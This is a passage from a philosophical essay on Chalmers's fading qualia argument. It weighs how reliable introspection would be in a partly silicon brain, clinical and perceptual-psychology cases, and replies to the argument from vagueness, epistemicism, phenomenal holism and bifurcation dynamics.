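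In a remark that Schwitzgebel quotes, Block observes that familiar cases "provide no precedent for such massive unreliability". Some neurological patients may be exceptions. Even without them, the remark would help Chalmers only a little, because there is no precedent for Joe's half-silicon brain either, and so familiar cases are weak evidence about how well he would introspect.

Block also has reasons unrelated to silicon for doubting the premise. He distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which is the subject's cognitive access to an experience. Mogensen describes him as favouring a theory much like the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's, on which activity in limited areas at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience. The parts of the brain that produce reports may have no access to this activity. If so, healthy people could have experiences they can't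 introspect.

This makes it easier to believe that people's judgements can fail to match their experience. But a person who can't access some of her experience will report less than she has, whereas Joe reports a roar and a throbbing headache when he has only a rumble and a twinge. A theory that explains underreporting needn't make overreporting any more likely.

### From ordinary people to Joe

The evidence for Chalmers's premise comes from a narrow range of subjects. In the post on universal theories, Schwitzgebel supposes that researchers find some feature that always goes with consciousness in humans. Humans also have a metabolism, animal drives and an evolutionary history, so the researchers would have discovered only that the feature goes with consciousness in beings that also have these properties. Similarly, everyone whose introspection we have good reason to trust has had a brain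 made of neurons.

The evidence that introspection is accurate comes mainly from human adults, a much narrower group than biological beings in general. A dog can show which colours it can tell apart but can't tell us how vivid it takes its experience to be. Schwitzgebel warns that beings who can introspect may be a small, unrepresentative fraction of conscious beings.

We can use Bayes's rule again to see what this evidence supports. Consider two generalisations:

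- **Broad:** Conscious subjects with a normal functional organisation judge their experience correctly.
- **Narrow:** They judge it correctly as long as the parts of the brain that normally produce it are made of neurons, but not when silicon has replaced those parts.

Suppose someone is 70% confident in the broad generalisation and 30% confident in the narrow one, because the broad one is simpler. She then meets a million ordinary people who judge their headaches correctly. Both generalisations predict this equally well, so she should still be 70% confident in the broad one. The million cases give her no further reason to think the pattern extends to Joe, and she still favours the broad generalisation only because it is simpler.

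That preference isn't arbitrary, because we need some reason to think a restriction matters. Everyone whose introspection we trust has also lived on or near the Earth, but nobody would expect a person born on Mars to be wrong about her headaches.

But someone who thinks that experience may require neurons has a reason to accept the narrow generalisation. If silicon can't produce the experience of red but can send the signals that normally go with it, then a system that judges its experience by those signals will make mistakes when silicon replaces the relevant neurons. The narrow generalisation follows from her view about experience and this account of introspection, so it isn't an arbitrary exception. Chalmers can question this account, but if Joe's experience has faded, his functional judgements are wrong on any account of introspection.

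So the premise doesn't beg the question by assuming that silicon can support experience. But which subjects it covers depends partly on whether neurons matter, which is what the argument is meant to settle. Suppose for simplicity that experience can't disappear abruptly, and that someone is 50% confident that experience requires neurons. If neurons are required, some system like Joe will misjudge its experience, so she can't also be 90% confident that all such systems would judge correctly. Chalmers would tell her to keep the 90% and become less confident that neurons are required. Schwitzgebel would say that she was never entitled to 90% for partly silicon subjects, because all her evidence came from people with ordinary brains.

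Schwitzgebel seems closer to right about what she was entitled to conclude, though she should give some weight to the simplicity of the broad generalisation. It seems reasonable for her confidence that experience requires neurons to fall to 40% or perhaps 30%, but a fall to 5% seems much harder to justify.

Our evidence that introspection is reliable in ordinary people is also limited. We can check what someone says about the colour of a shirt by looking at the shirt, but when she says that it looks vivid to her, we can check this only against her behaviour, her brain activity and her other reports. If these were all normal but her experience was fainter than she said, we would still count her report as accurate. Ordinary people could therefore make mistakes like Joe's without anyone noticing.

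Chalmers can appeal again to direct acquaintance to rule out this mistake in his own case, and each reader can do the same. It also seems reasonable to assume that other people with similar brains are similar in this respect. But this reasoning relies on the resemblance between brains, and Joe's brain has the same organisation as ours but is made of a different material. An opponent who thinks the material matters will say that Joe's brain isn't similar enough to ours for the reasoning to apply to him.

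We could check the reports of partly silicon subjects if we had another way to know what they experience. But this would take a theory of consciousness that applied to silicon as well as to neurons. Schwitzgebel notes that a recent review by Anil Seth and Tim Bayne lists 22 major candidate theories of consciousness, and researchers still depend on human introspection to choose between them.

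## Human cases in which experience, memory and report come apart

Neurologists have met blind people who insist that they can see, and psychologists have removed the colour from most of a scene without healthy viewers noticing. Such cases might make Joe, whose half-silicon brain is hypothetical, more believable. How much they help depends on exactly what these people get wrong and whether anything besides their experience has changed.

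### Blind patients who say they can see

People with Anton syndrome are blind and don't realise it. The damage is usually in the visual areas at the back of the brain, not in the eyes. A patient may confidently describe a visitor's clothes and get them wrong. If she has no visual experience, she is awake, able to hold a conversation and badly mistaken about an entire field of her experience. Like Joe, she apparently reports more than she experiences.

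Chalmers replies that these patients are no longer fully rational. When something has damaged the way a person forms beliefs, he says, "anything goes", and she might just as easily believe that she is Napoleon or that the moon is pink. Joe draws sensible conclusions, has no psychiatric disorder and doesn't make up stories as these patients do.

Block points out that patients who deny one disability may complain about others at the same time. We wouldn't expect them to be so selective if nothing constrained their beliefs, so "anything goes" seems too strong. His own example is anosognosia for hemiplegia, in which people paralysed on one side deny the paralysis. When a doctor asks such a patient to raise his paralysed arm, he says that he is raising it, although it stays still in full view. Block cites Fotopoulou and colleagues, who argue that hallucination probably doesn't explain this. If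 they are right, the patient may be experiencing a motionless arm while claiming that it is moving.

Block grants that these patients are irrational. They fall over when they try to walk, because they don't know that one leg is paralysed. But he doesn't think people have to be irrational for their judgements to stop matching their experience. Rationality mostly involves reasoning, evaluating and deciding, and all of these could work normally in someone whose thoughts no longer reflected his experience. Block thinks Joe might be such a person.

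This is a reasonable hypothesis about how minds could fail, but the patients don't confirm it, because their reasoning has failed too. It is also unclear what they experience. A patient who says "I'm raising it" is making a claim about his arm, not his experience. Block has watched many videos of these patients, and in none does anyone ask the patient, while he is trying to move, whether he experiences his arm moving. Similarly, a blind patient with Anton syndrome might mistake vivid mental images for sight. She would then be right that she was having visual experiences but wrong about their source. Examiners can also often find signs that such patients know, at some level, that they are blind.

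Mogensen compares patients with Anton syndrome to a version of Joe who has lost all his visual experience and nothing else. He thinks Chalmers needs to explain why it is so much harder to accept that this Joe is possible than that these patients exist.

Chalmers has a good answer, which rests on the patient's loss of function rather than on rationality. She can no longer sort the basketball shirts by shade, catch a ball or find the door. Whatever part of her brain produces her judgements about how well she sees has lost its usual source of information, so it isn't surprising that those judgements are wrong. Joe can still do all these things, and the same part of his brain receives exactly the signals it always did. Someone who shares Block's view of pathology will say that replacing neurons with silicon is damage too, even if it preserves every signal. But the patients' cases don't support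 that argument, because their damage does not preserve the signals. They show that a person can be wrong about a whole sense at once, and that this happens when part of the brain stops working.

### Colour drained from the edge of vision

A mistake that healthy people make can't be dismissed as a symptom of illness. In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) used virtual-reality headsets to show 160 people filmed scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal or a group of street dancers. The viewers were only asked to look around as they normally would. Each viewer saw five scenes, each for 20 seconds. Seven seconds into the last scene, the colour began to fade from everything except a circle around the point where the viewer was looking. An eye tracker moved the circle with the viewer's gaze. The colour took five seconds to fade, and everything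 outside the circle was black and white for the remaining eight.

The experimenter asked four questions, starting with whether the viewer had noticed anything strange and ending with whether anything had been different about the colours. Afterwards the viewer returned to the same scene while the experimenter switched the surrounding colour on and off and explained what had happened. Cohen and colleagues counted viewers as unaware only if they answered no to every question and then confirmed that they had missed the change.

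When the circle had a radius of 10 degrees, which is less than 5% of the normal field of view, 30% of people were unaware that colour was missing. The figure rose to 50%, 65% and 83% as the radius increased to 17.5, 25 and 32.5 degrees, with 40 people tested at each size. Once the experimenter pointed out the missing colour, everyone could see that it was gone and was astonished to have missed it.

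This looks like a loss of experience that a rational, healthy person fails to notice. But there are several accounts of what happened, and they differ about whether the viewers lost any experience at all:

| What happened at the edge of vision | Did experience fade? | What the viewer got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She experienced colour, then grey, and missed the change | Yes | Whether her experience had changed |
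| She noticed the grey and forgot it before the questions | Yes | What she had experienced seconds earlier |
| She had never experienced much colour there | No, or hardly | How colourful her experience normally is |
| Her brain went on filling in the colour | No | Only what was on the screen |

Cohen and colleagues accept that an experiment like theirs may be unable, even in principle, to distinguish not noticing from forgetting, because participants are questioned afterwards. They favour not noticing because they would find it surprising if people were aware that colour had gone from over 95% of their view and then immediately forgot. They also cite earlier experiments on simpler displays that tried to separate the two explanations and consistently favoured not noticing. These are good reasons for doubting the second row of the table, but they don't help in choosing among the other rows.

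The account that there was never much colour is the most useful to someone who believes in fading qualia, because it would support Schwitzgebel's suggestion that healthy people can be wrong for years about how much they experience. But this error, like the ones he describes, is about things they aren't attending to.

Joe is wrong about how a red shirt looks even while he stares at it, whereas the headset always left full colour within 4 degrees of the centre of the viewer's gaze. Attention also made a large difference. In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues asked 20 people who had taken part in the first one to watch for the loss of colour and press a button when they saw it. These people could detect it reliably until the coloured circle reached a radius of about 37.5 degrees. They still missed the loss of colour across a good part of the scene, but they did far better than the people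 who hadn't known what to look for, an improvement Joe can't make by trying.

Memory may affect whether people notice that colour is missing from their peripheral vision. In *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026), twelve people studied five scenes in virtual reality. Later, just before they turned their heads towards a new view, six of them saw a neighbouring part of a scene they had studied and the other six saw plain grey. On the last trial, the new view had colour only in a central circle. Two of the six who had seen part of a studied scene noticed the missing colour, and none of those who had seen grey did.

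The difference that Zivsak and colleagues describe as significant amounts to two people, since each person had only one such trial. If two of the twelve would have noticed in either condition, random assignment would put both in the first group about 23% of the time (15 of 66 possible cases). So chance could easily explain the result.

If the result holds up in a larger sample, it is interesting because one might expect viewers whose memory supplied the missing colour to be less likely to notice its absence. Zivsak and colleagues suggest that memory creates an expectation of what comes next, and that people become aware of the grey when it violates that expectation. Joe's memory record would create the same expectations as the spectator's, but the signals from his eyes match them, so nothing would surprise him.

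### Slow changes in plain view

The missing colour in the headset was always at the edge of vision, but people also miss changes in front of them, even while looking for a change. Psychologists had long known that this happens when a change coincides with a flicker, a blink or a cut in a film. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) asked whether it could also happen without an interruption.

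In one experiment, people looked for changes between two versions of a photograph, one with an object, such as a chimney, and one without it. When one version instantly replaced the other, nine people found 97% of the changes. When the first version dissolved into the second over 12 seconds, eleven people clicked where they thought something had changed and found only 64%. Another thirteen saw the two versions with a quarter-second blank between them and found 57%, which isn't significantly different from 64%. In a second experiment, objects changed colour instead of appearing or disappearing, and people did worse with the slow change than with the blank.

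These viewers missed a change, but nothing suggests that they were wrong about how the picture looked when the film ended. The same is true of the owner of the yellowed kitchen. The slow films are an excellent example of a fade that goes unnoticed, but they don't show anyone misjudging the experience she is having now.

We can learn more about memory from experiments on slow change blindness. Frey, Koenig and colleagues, including Block, examined what people retain while they are missing a change (*Memory representations during slow change blindness*, 2024). Each participant watched a 20-second video of a picture in which a large area in the middle slowly changed colour for 16 seconds. Three quick changes elsewhere made it clear that the picture wasn't static. A mask then covered the coloured area, and a recorded word indicated which part of the picture to think about. When the mask disappeared,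 the area had a colour from some point in the video, such as the first or last, and the participant said whether it matched the colour shown just before the mask.

The experimenters used two kinds of mask. A plain grey one should leave brief visual traces undisturbed, while a detailed cartoon should erase them. The results suggested that people who missed the change had two memories of the area. One was precise but fragile, and contained only the recent colours. The other lasted longer but was too coarse to distinguish the stages of the change. So even if people had compared what they remembered with what they saw, they wouldn't have learned much.

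In the earlier model of the spectator's check, she compares a stored judgement of 1.0 with a new one and looks for a difference of at least 0.1. Frey and colleagues describe two ways in which the stored judgement can be inadequate. It may have been updated so that it no longer describes the start, or it may still describe the start but too vaguely, like a record of "somewhere between 0.5 and 1.0". Neither problem explains the half-silicon spectator's failure, because her check would fail even with a perfect record.

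How often people miss slow changes also depends on the picture. According to *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, people consistently missed colour changes more often in some images than in others, whichever pair of colours the experimenters used. So none of these percentages is a general measure of how well people keep track of their experience.

### Squeezing a hand under anaesthesia

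In all the cases so far, people claim more experience than they have or fail to notice that it has changed. Under general anaesthesia, a person may have an experience and later deny having had it.

Anaesthetists often give a drug that paralyses the muscles, so a patient who became conscious during an operation couldn't tell anyone. The isolated forearm technique lets the patient respond with one hand. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around that arm before giving the drug, to keep the drug out of the hand, and someone then asks the patient to squeeze. A minority of patients do, and most of those remember nothing about it afterwards.

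Squeezing on request suggests that the patient hears and understands, and probably that she is conscious. A sceptic could say that a brain might follow a simple instruction without any experience. If she is conscious, her experience leaves no memory that she can report, so when she says the next day that she felt nothing, she is mistaken, though rational and sincere.

This is the reverse of the ten-minute gap discussed earlier, in which the spectator had a detailed record of minutes she didn't experience. Here the patient was conscious but has no record of it. In both cases, a later report can add little to the record it draws on. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of 1,000 patients are conscious for a while during an operation and that the drugs erase the memory in 45 of them. A doctor who relied on interviews afterward would find 5 cases and underestimate the number tenfold.

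The patient, though, is mistaken about the past because drugs stopped her brain from storing what happened. She might have judged her situation correctly at the time, whereas Joe is wrong about his experience of the shirts while he is looking at them.

The cuff also supports Chalmers's reply to Searle about paralysed patients. Without the cuff, a conscious patient and an unconscious one may lie equally still, even though their brain activity differs.

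### Pictures remembered as duller than they were

Pruss's example of a stubbed toe suggested that the feel of an experience can fade from memory even when we still remember that it happened. In 2019 the psychologists Cooper, Kensinger and Ritchey tested something similar by having people study photographs that varied in brightness and strength of colour. When participants later adjusted each photograph to match their memory of it, they generally made it duller than the one they had seen.

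This may be because people come to remember a dull picture, or because they faintly recollect a bright one and don't fully allow for the faintness when they adjust the image. On the scale used earlier, a person should divide a recollection of 0.3 by 0.3 to get back to the original 1.0. If she divides by 0.35 instead, she will set the picture to about 0.86. We can't tell from the adjustments alone which happened, because both produce the same setting.

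Fading of this sort could hide a real loss of vividness in an ordinary person. If someone's eyesight dulls by 14% over several years and her memory of how things used to look dulls by the same amount, the present will seem to match the past. An optician could still measure the change in her eyes, and the adjustment task would reveal the change in her memory. But the half-silicon spectator would set every picture exactly where she would have set it with her old brain.

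### Why no experiment on reports could produce a Joe

In all of these cases, the person functions differently from how they would have without the loss. The blind patient has lost her visual processing. The headset and the slow films change the light that reaches the viewer's eyes. The anaesthetised patient's brain stores no record, and the people with faded memories turn a picture down too far. Some of these differences are obvious, and others took some ingenuity to find.

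A person can describe two things identically while her brain treats them differently. Very fine black and white stripes, with more than 50 pairs to a degree of visual angle, look like plain grey. Block describes an experiment in which Shang He and Donald MacLeod used lasers to project stripes like these onto the retina. People couldn't see the stripes, but afterwards the stripes distorted how they saw other tilted lines, as strongly as visible stripes do. Someone who relied only on what people reported seeing would have concluded that the stripes and a grey patch had the same effect. To show that a real person was like Joe, an experimenter would have to rule out every difference of this sort.

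Block uses the experiment for a different purpose, to argue that the retina and the first visual area of the cortex are probably not part of the physical basis of visual experience, because they register differences that people don't experience. We know that people don't experience these differences only because they say that the stripes and the grey look alike. So Block trusts people's judgements here, although he thinks that Joe's judgements could differ greatly from his experience. This is consistent, since the people in the experiment have ordinary brains. But it shows that the science of consciousness depends heavily on trusting people's judgements about their experience, and Joe's case puts that trust in question.

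Suppose an experimenter had a subject whose functioning was completely preserved, and wanted to show that the subject's experience had faded. Any difference in what the subject said, did or stored would show only that she wasn't an isomorph, as with Joe's answers to the doctor. Without such a difference, the experimenter could only examine what her brain is made of. A scan could show that half of it is silicon, but it couldn't show that her experience had faded unless we already had a theory on which silicon produces less experience.

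Restoring Joe's neurons and asking him to compare his experiences wouldn't reveal whether they had faded, because he would say that nothing had changed. This would be Chalmers's dancing qualia experiment. The comparison worked for Cohen and colleagues because switching the missing colour on and off changed what reached their viewers' eyes, and the viewers saw it immediately.

Chalmers considered carrying out that experiment on himself, but wrote that there was no point because "we know what the result will be". He would report a constant shade of red. Yet he also thought that the experiment would leave him even more convinced that function determines experience, and that "the evidence will be hard to seriously dispute". These remarks don't fit together well, since a report that both sides can predict shouldn't change anyone's mind.

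Chalmers's opponents face the same obstacle. Block objects that Chalmers argues from the armchair, and that we need to study the mechanisms by which experience produces judgements. Studying them would improve our understanding of the blind patients and of people who don't notice a loss of colour. But an investigator can identify such a mechanism only by its effects, and Joe's parts have the same effects as the spectator's.

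This also weakens one argument on Chalmers's side, which relies on the observation that whenever people turn out to be badly wrong about their experience, doctors or psychologists can find some difference in function that goes with it. Researchers discover errors about experience by finding differences in what people say, do or remember, so they would have missed any error that came with no such difference.

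## Ways experience could end while every report stays the same

Suppose that Robot feels nothing and the chips have changed nothing the spectator says, judges or stores. Her experience must then have ended somewhere in the series. Chalmers considers two ways this could happen, an abrupt loss and a fade, and finds both very hard to believe. His opponents have proposed several others, most of which are meant to avoid a case like Joe, who is plainly conscious and sees pink but judges that he sees bright red.

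### Between vivid and absent

Many words have no exact boundary. Some men, for example, are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Mogensen argues that "conscious" may be such a word, which would give Chalmers's opponents a third option.

Call the spectator's whole experience of the game E. She definitely has E when the surgeons have replaced only a few neurons, and the resulting system definitely lacks it when they have replaced nearly all of them. In between, it is indeterminate whether the system has E, but determinate that it has no *other* experience. So nobody sees pink shirts and takes them for red ones at any stage. If we count Joe as having E, he is right that the shirts look bright red. If we don't, he has no experience at all and makes the same mistake as Robot, and anyone who denies organisational invariance has already accepted that Robot makes it.

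Mogensen's reason for saying that Joe could have no other experience comes from a biological theory on which E is a certain pattern of brain activity, much as water is H₂O. A different liquid that was clear and drinkable wouldn't be water, and on this theory the same pattern in something other than a brain wouldn't be E. Any different experience would have to be a different pattern, but the chips preserve the pattern throughout the surgery. The only change is that it becomes less and less clear that the pattern is *brain* activity.

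He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some point it becomes unclear whether the pedestal still holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of Plato or a blurry bronze of Aristotle.

One theory of vagueness, supervaluationism, considers every reasonable way of making a vague word exact. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five reasonable cut-offs for counting as a brain: at least 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% neurons. A statement is true if it is true on all five, false if it is false on all five, and indeterminate otherwise. On some versions, a statement is truer the more cut-offs make it true.

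| Neurons left | Cut-offs on which the system has a brain | "This system has E" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 of 5 | True |
| 65% | 4 of 5 | Indeterminate, closer to true |
| 45% | 2 of 5 | Indeterminate, closer to false |
| 20% | 0 of 5 | False |

No particular replacement definitely ends the experience, because for each one, most of the possible cut-offs fall elsewhere. So "this step took her from E to nothing" is not true of any step, and in that sense nothing disappears suddenly. The statement that she has E gradually becomes less true, without the colours she experiences getting any paler.

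Wherever the cut-off is drawn, one step ends E. The theory therefore makes it true that some replacement ends her vivid experience, even though this isn't true of any particular replacement. Mogensen admits this, and offers a second account partly for readers who find it troubling.

Joe's memories have the same status as his perceptions. Picturing the first quarter is part of his total experience, so halfway through the series it is indeterminate whether he has any phenomenal memory of that quarter. He definitely doesn't have a faint one, because wherever the cut-off is drawn, he either pictures the shirts as clearly as the spectator would or doesn't picture them at all. If surgeons gave him his neurons back overnight, he would definitely picture the game the next day. But it would be indeterminate whether he was remembering an experience or only drawing on the record of a game he had never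 experienced.

If Joe insists that he is definitely conscious, he is wrong. Mogensen replies that this error doesn't conflict with anything we have observed. Chalmers bases his claim about introspection on familiar conscious beings, none of which are uncontroversial borderline cases.

Mogensen's account also withstands Chalmers's switch argument, which needs two neighbouring systems whose experiences differ noticeably. On this account, all the conscious systems in the series have the same experience, so none has a paler one to switch to.

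### Whether the series is a sorites

Chalmers's argument relies on many tiny steps, which may remind people of the sorites paradox. If taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, someone who removes the grains one at a time will still have a heap when a single grain is left. One might suspect that Chalmers reasons the same way about neurons. On this reading, the spectator is conscious and replacing one neuron never makes a conscious being unconscious, so Robot is conscious.

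Chalmers answers that he doesn't use the middle premise. He allows, at least for the sake of argument, that a system with only a trace of experience might lose it when the next chip goes in. But he denies that a single chip could take someone from *vivid* experience to none.

This reply seems right. Chalmers's premise is like the claim that nobody goes from being rich to having nothing by losing a penny. That claim leads to no paradox, because there are many levels of wealth in between. The claim that nobody stops being rich by losing a penny does lead to one, because applying it repeatedly implies that a person with no money is rich.

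But the fading qualia argument is safe from objections based on vagueness only if there are intermediate stages between full experience and none. Someone who loses a fortune a penny at a time is moderately well off for a while, and Chalmers expects experience to pass through a similar middle stage before it disappears. Mogensen denies this, so he can agree that the argument isn't a sorites and still use vagueness to answer it.

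Chalmers's own position is also harder to maintain than his reply suggests. Mogensen points out that elsewhere in the 1996 book, Chalmers finds it odd that adding one element could make an unconscious system conscious. Chalmers also thinks that consciousness has no borderline cases. If such a sharp threshold is impossible and there are no borderline cases, then no series of small steps can lead from experience to its absence, which brings back the sorites premise. Chalmers can avoid this by saying that a sharp threshold is odd but possible.

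### The dispute over borderline cases

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, Searle, Colin McGinn and Michael Tye, share the intuition that consciousness has no borderline cases. On this view, there either is something it is like to be a creature or there isn't. Even someone whose experience is dim, confused or fleeting is definitely having an experience.

Mogensen says that few people have given explicit arguments for the view that consciousness has no borderline cases, and that those arguments face serious challenges. He also argues against the view on evolutionary grounds. Evolution led from single cells to human beings through a very long series of small changes. If there are no borderline cases, then either there was a first conscious creature, whose parents felt nothing, or consciousness didn't begin anywhere in the series. The second option leaves panpsychism, on which everything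 is conscious, or eliminativism, on which nothing is. Godfrey-Smith and Schwitzgebel have made similar arguments.

He adds that insisting on a sharp boundary here comes close to begging the question. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who thinks consciousness is a kind of brain activity should expect consciousness to be vague too. The same goes for nearly every mainstream theory of its physical basis.

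The evolutionary argument is good, but it supports less than Mogensen needs. The first creatures that might have been conscious presumably had very simple experiences, if any. Joe's case is borderline between no experience and the experience of an entire basketball game, with the roar of the crowd and a throbbing headache. Someone could accept that the early creatures were borderline cases and still find it incredible that Joe is one. Only the biological theory gives us a reason to expect cases like Joe's, because only that theory makes his consciousness depend on whether a rich and unchanged pattern counts as brain activity.

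How much this matters depends on what one thinks consciousness is. If experience is simply brain activity, it is no stranger for experience to be indeterminate than for the bronze statue to be. Chalmers thinks instead that a basic law of nature connects experience with the physical world. A word as loose as "brain" would be surprising in a basic law, so he can fairly say that vagueness does little to make an unconscious Robot more plausible on his view. This reply works only for people who share his view, which limits his argument, since he meant it to persuade those who don't.

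### A sentence in ever fainter pencil

Some philosophers, called epistemicists, think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On their view, a precise number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else, and there is one neuron whose replacement would mean that the spectator's brain was no longer a brain. If E is a kind of brain activity and no other experience takes its place, replacing that neuron would end her vivid experience all at once.

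Mogensen argues that an epistemicist needn't be embarrassed by this. He imagines writing the same sentence, about a person called Teru in bright yellow socks, again and again in fainter and fainter pencil. Eventually the pencil leaves no sentence on the page, but as long as there is a sentence to read, it describes the socks as bright yellow. The marks that carry the content can fade while the content stays the same.

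He suggests that an experience is also a vehicle that carries content. The spectator's experience of a yellow jersey presents something yellow, but the experience itself presumably isn't yellow. As the chips go in, the vehicle degrades but keeps presenting the game exactly as before, much as a fading sentence keeps its meaning while it is still legible. When too little of the vehicle is left to present anything, the experience goes from vivid to absent all at once.

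Mogensen explains why Joe doesn't notice by appealing to the weak form of transparency, which says that people are at least rarely aware, or aware only with difficulty, of anything about an experience apart from what it presents. Joe would be bafflingly out of touch with his experience only if he were wrong about how it presents the world. But he is right about that, because his experience presents bright red shirts and he judges that the shirts look bright red. His experience may differ from the spectator's in some other way, but people aren't good at detecting such differences.

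On this account, Joe's phenomenal memory is intact halfway through the replacement. He recalls the roar of the crowd as just as loud as the spectator would, although chips have replaced half of the cells behind the recollection. His memory is accurate and doesn't fade relative to what he sees or hears. It then disappears along with the rest of his experience.

The comparison with a faint sentence shows that something can wear away gradually and stop carrying its content suddenly, but it is less clear what wears away in Joe. If he could feel the difference, his experience would be fading in the ordinary way. If he can't, "degraded" seems to mean only that the vehicle contains more silicon. A faint sentence is also harder to read, whereas Joe's half-silicon vehicle affects the rest of his brain exactly as the original did.

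Pain raises a further difficulty. The yellow of the jersey plausibly belongs to what the experience presents, but the awfulness of a headache may not belong only to what the headache presents. If some of the awfulness belongs to the experience itself, and that part could shrink to a twinge, then Joe's failure to notice would be baffling after all. Mogensen could reply that how much a pain hurts is also part of its content, as some of the theories of pain mentioned earlier imply, but his account would then depend on one of those theories.

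Another objection is that any cut-off would be arbitrary. Epistemicists already believe that every vague word has a hidden cut-off, but this one may be harder to accept because so much changes when it is crossed. A pile that loses the grain that makes it a heap is otherwise almost unchanged, whereas a spectator who loses the decisive neuron stops experiencing colour and noise altogether. Mogensen thinks that anyone who seriously believes one neuron can make the difference between a brain and a non-brain, and that experience requires a brain, should accept this result. That seems correct, though some people will take it as a reason to doubt one of the two beliefs.

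### When the visual areas go first

Both of Mogensen's accounts seem to fail in the earlier case where the surgeons replace only the neurons that encode visual information. If experience is brain activity, we would expect the spectator to keep hearing the crowd and describing the red shirts while seeing nothing.

To avoid this, Mogensen relies on phenomenal holism, the view that a person's total experience at a moment is more fundamental than its parts. On his version, the sound of the crowd is conscious only because it belongs to a conscious whole. If a total experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, then the activity in the hearing areas is an experience only as part of that pattern.

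So the spectator can't lose her sight and keep her hearing in this way. If the larger pattern still counts as brain activity, all of E occurs, including the red of the shirts. If it doesn't, none of E occurs. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether she has any of these experiences.

One might object that people with damage to the visual cortex can go blind and still hear. Mogensen answers that their brains have settled into a different overall pattern, which visual information doesn't contribute to. In the spectator's half-silicon brain, visual information still contributes, so the pattern is the same as before.

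If the visual areas are a fairly small part of the brain, the whole may still clearly count as a brain after chips replace all of them. The spectator then sees the red shirts as vividly as ever. So a biological theory of this kind implies that silicon can help to produce the experience of red, provided that enough of the rest of the brain still consists of neurons. It also implies that replacing neurons in the *hearing* areas could later make it indeterminate whether she sees anything.

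The same reasoning applies if the surgeons start with the cells she uses to recall colours. On the earlier simple assumption that vividness depends on the neurons left in each area, her phenomenal memory would fade while her sight stayed vivid. On the holistic view, her recollections would stay vivid too and would not become indeterminate until the rest of her experience did, so she would never clearly see red while failing to recall it clearly.

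Mogensen gives several reasons to take holism seriously. It explains why a person's experiences at a given moment are parts of one overall experience. It also fits the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's theory that conscious experience involves synchronised activity across much of the brain, though Dehaene sees no reason why a simulation of that activity wouldn't be conscious. Chalmers accepts holism, with some caveats.

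Others reject holism, perhaps because they accept a local theory such as Lamme's. But local theories already cast doubt on Chalmers's premise, since they allow healthy people to have experiences they can't introspect. So Chalmers seems to face a dilemma: accepting holism allows Mogensen's reply, but rejecting it for Lamme's reasons weakens his own argument.

The dilemma leaves out at least two positions. One could reject holism for some other reason, as Geoffrey Lee does, although Mogensen thinks his own version of holism is weak enough to escape Lee's objections. One could also accept a local theory and still find Joe incredible, because Joe reports more experience than he has, rather than less.

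### A vivid state that collapses

Another way to defend abrupt loss is to find a law under which a tiny change has a large effect. Chalmers answered that even a steep dependence is continuous, so experience would still fade. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, reply that Chalmers overlooks the way many systems behave. A system often spends nearly all its time at or near a steady state, and a steady state can vanish after a very small change in whatever controls it. Mathematicians call such a change a bifurcation.

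Their example uses an equation for H, the vividness of a person's experience:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

The left side is the rate at which vividness changes. L corresponds to the number of active neurons, so it falls as the surgeons work. Vividness is steady when the right side is zero. This happens when H = 0, and also when L + H² − H⁴ = 0, which gives

H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) ÷ 2

The plus sign gives a stable vivid state, to which the system returns after a small disturbance. The minus sign gives a tipping point, below which vividness falls to zero.

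| L | Stable vivid state | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −0.10 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| −0.24 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −0.26 | None | None |

At L = −0.25, the square root is zero, so H² = 0.5 and H is about 0.71. The vivid state and the tipping point now have the same value. If L falls any further, the square root has no real value, and the only steady state left is H = 0. So as the chips go in, vividness falls gradually from 1 to about 0.71, then collapses to 0.

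This would help Chalmers's opponents in one respect. No settled system has a vividness of 0.5 or 0.1, so none sees the faintest pink while describing bright red. The worst case is a system at 0.71 that judges itself to be at 1.0, a much smaller mistake than Joe's. If recollections depend on H in the same way, one that had a vividness of 0.3 drops to about 0.21 just before the collapse. Seeing and recalling then fade in proportion, so the subject feels no mismatch between them. After the collapse, she still has her memory record but no phenomenal memory.

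Mogensen makes three criticisms. First, Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this; they say only that we shouldn't assume otherwise. Second, vividness still moves continuously from 0.71 to 0, and we can't tell from the equation whether it does so quickly or slowly in any ordinary sense. Only the stability of values changes abruptly, and stability isn't a quantity like vividness, so this doesn't contradict Chalmers's remark that magnitudes depend on one another continuously. Third, unstable values still count, because anyone with a vividness above zero is conscious.

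The second criticism is more damaging than it may look, because vividness can fall very slowly. At L = −0.26, a system with a vividness of 0.71 loses only about 0.007 per unit of time. If the step past the edge is a hundred times smaller, the fall takes about ten times as long, and one neuron out of more than 80 billion is a very small step. Depending on the units, the patient's experience could take a long time to fade, and during that time she would be the kind of subject Chalmers finds incredible.

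The equation also has the odd implication that, at L = −0.20, a system that starts out vivid stays vivid, while one that starts with no experience never gains any. So a factory-built half-silicon system that had never been conscious might feel nothing, while a surgical patient with the same parts in the same functional state saw red. H would have to be either a further physical variable that affects nothing else or something that isn't physical, and nobody has suggested what it might be.

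Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, use a bifurcation to account for the brain activity that accompanies conscious access. But the resulting jump in brain activity is a change in function, which the chips would reproduce. It therefore couldn't explain how experience ended while function stayed the same.

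### A brain that replays its own activity

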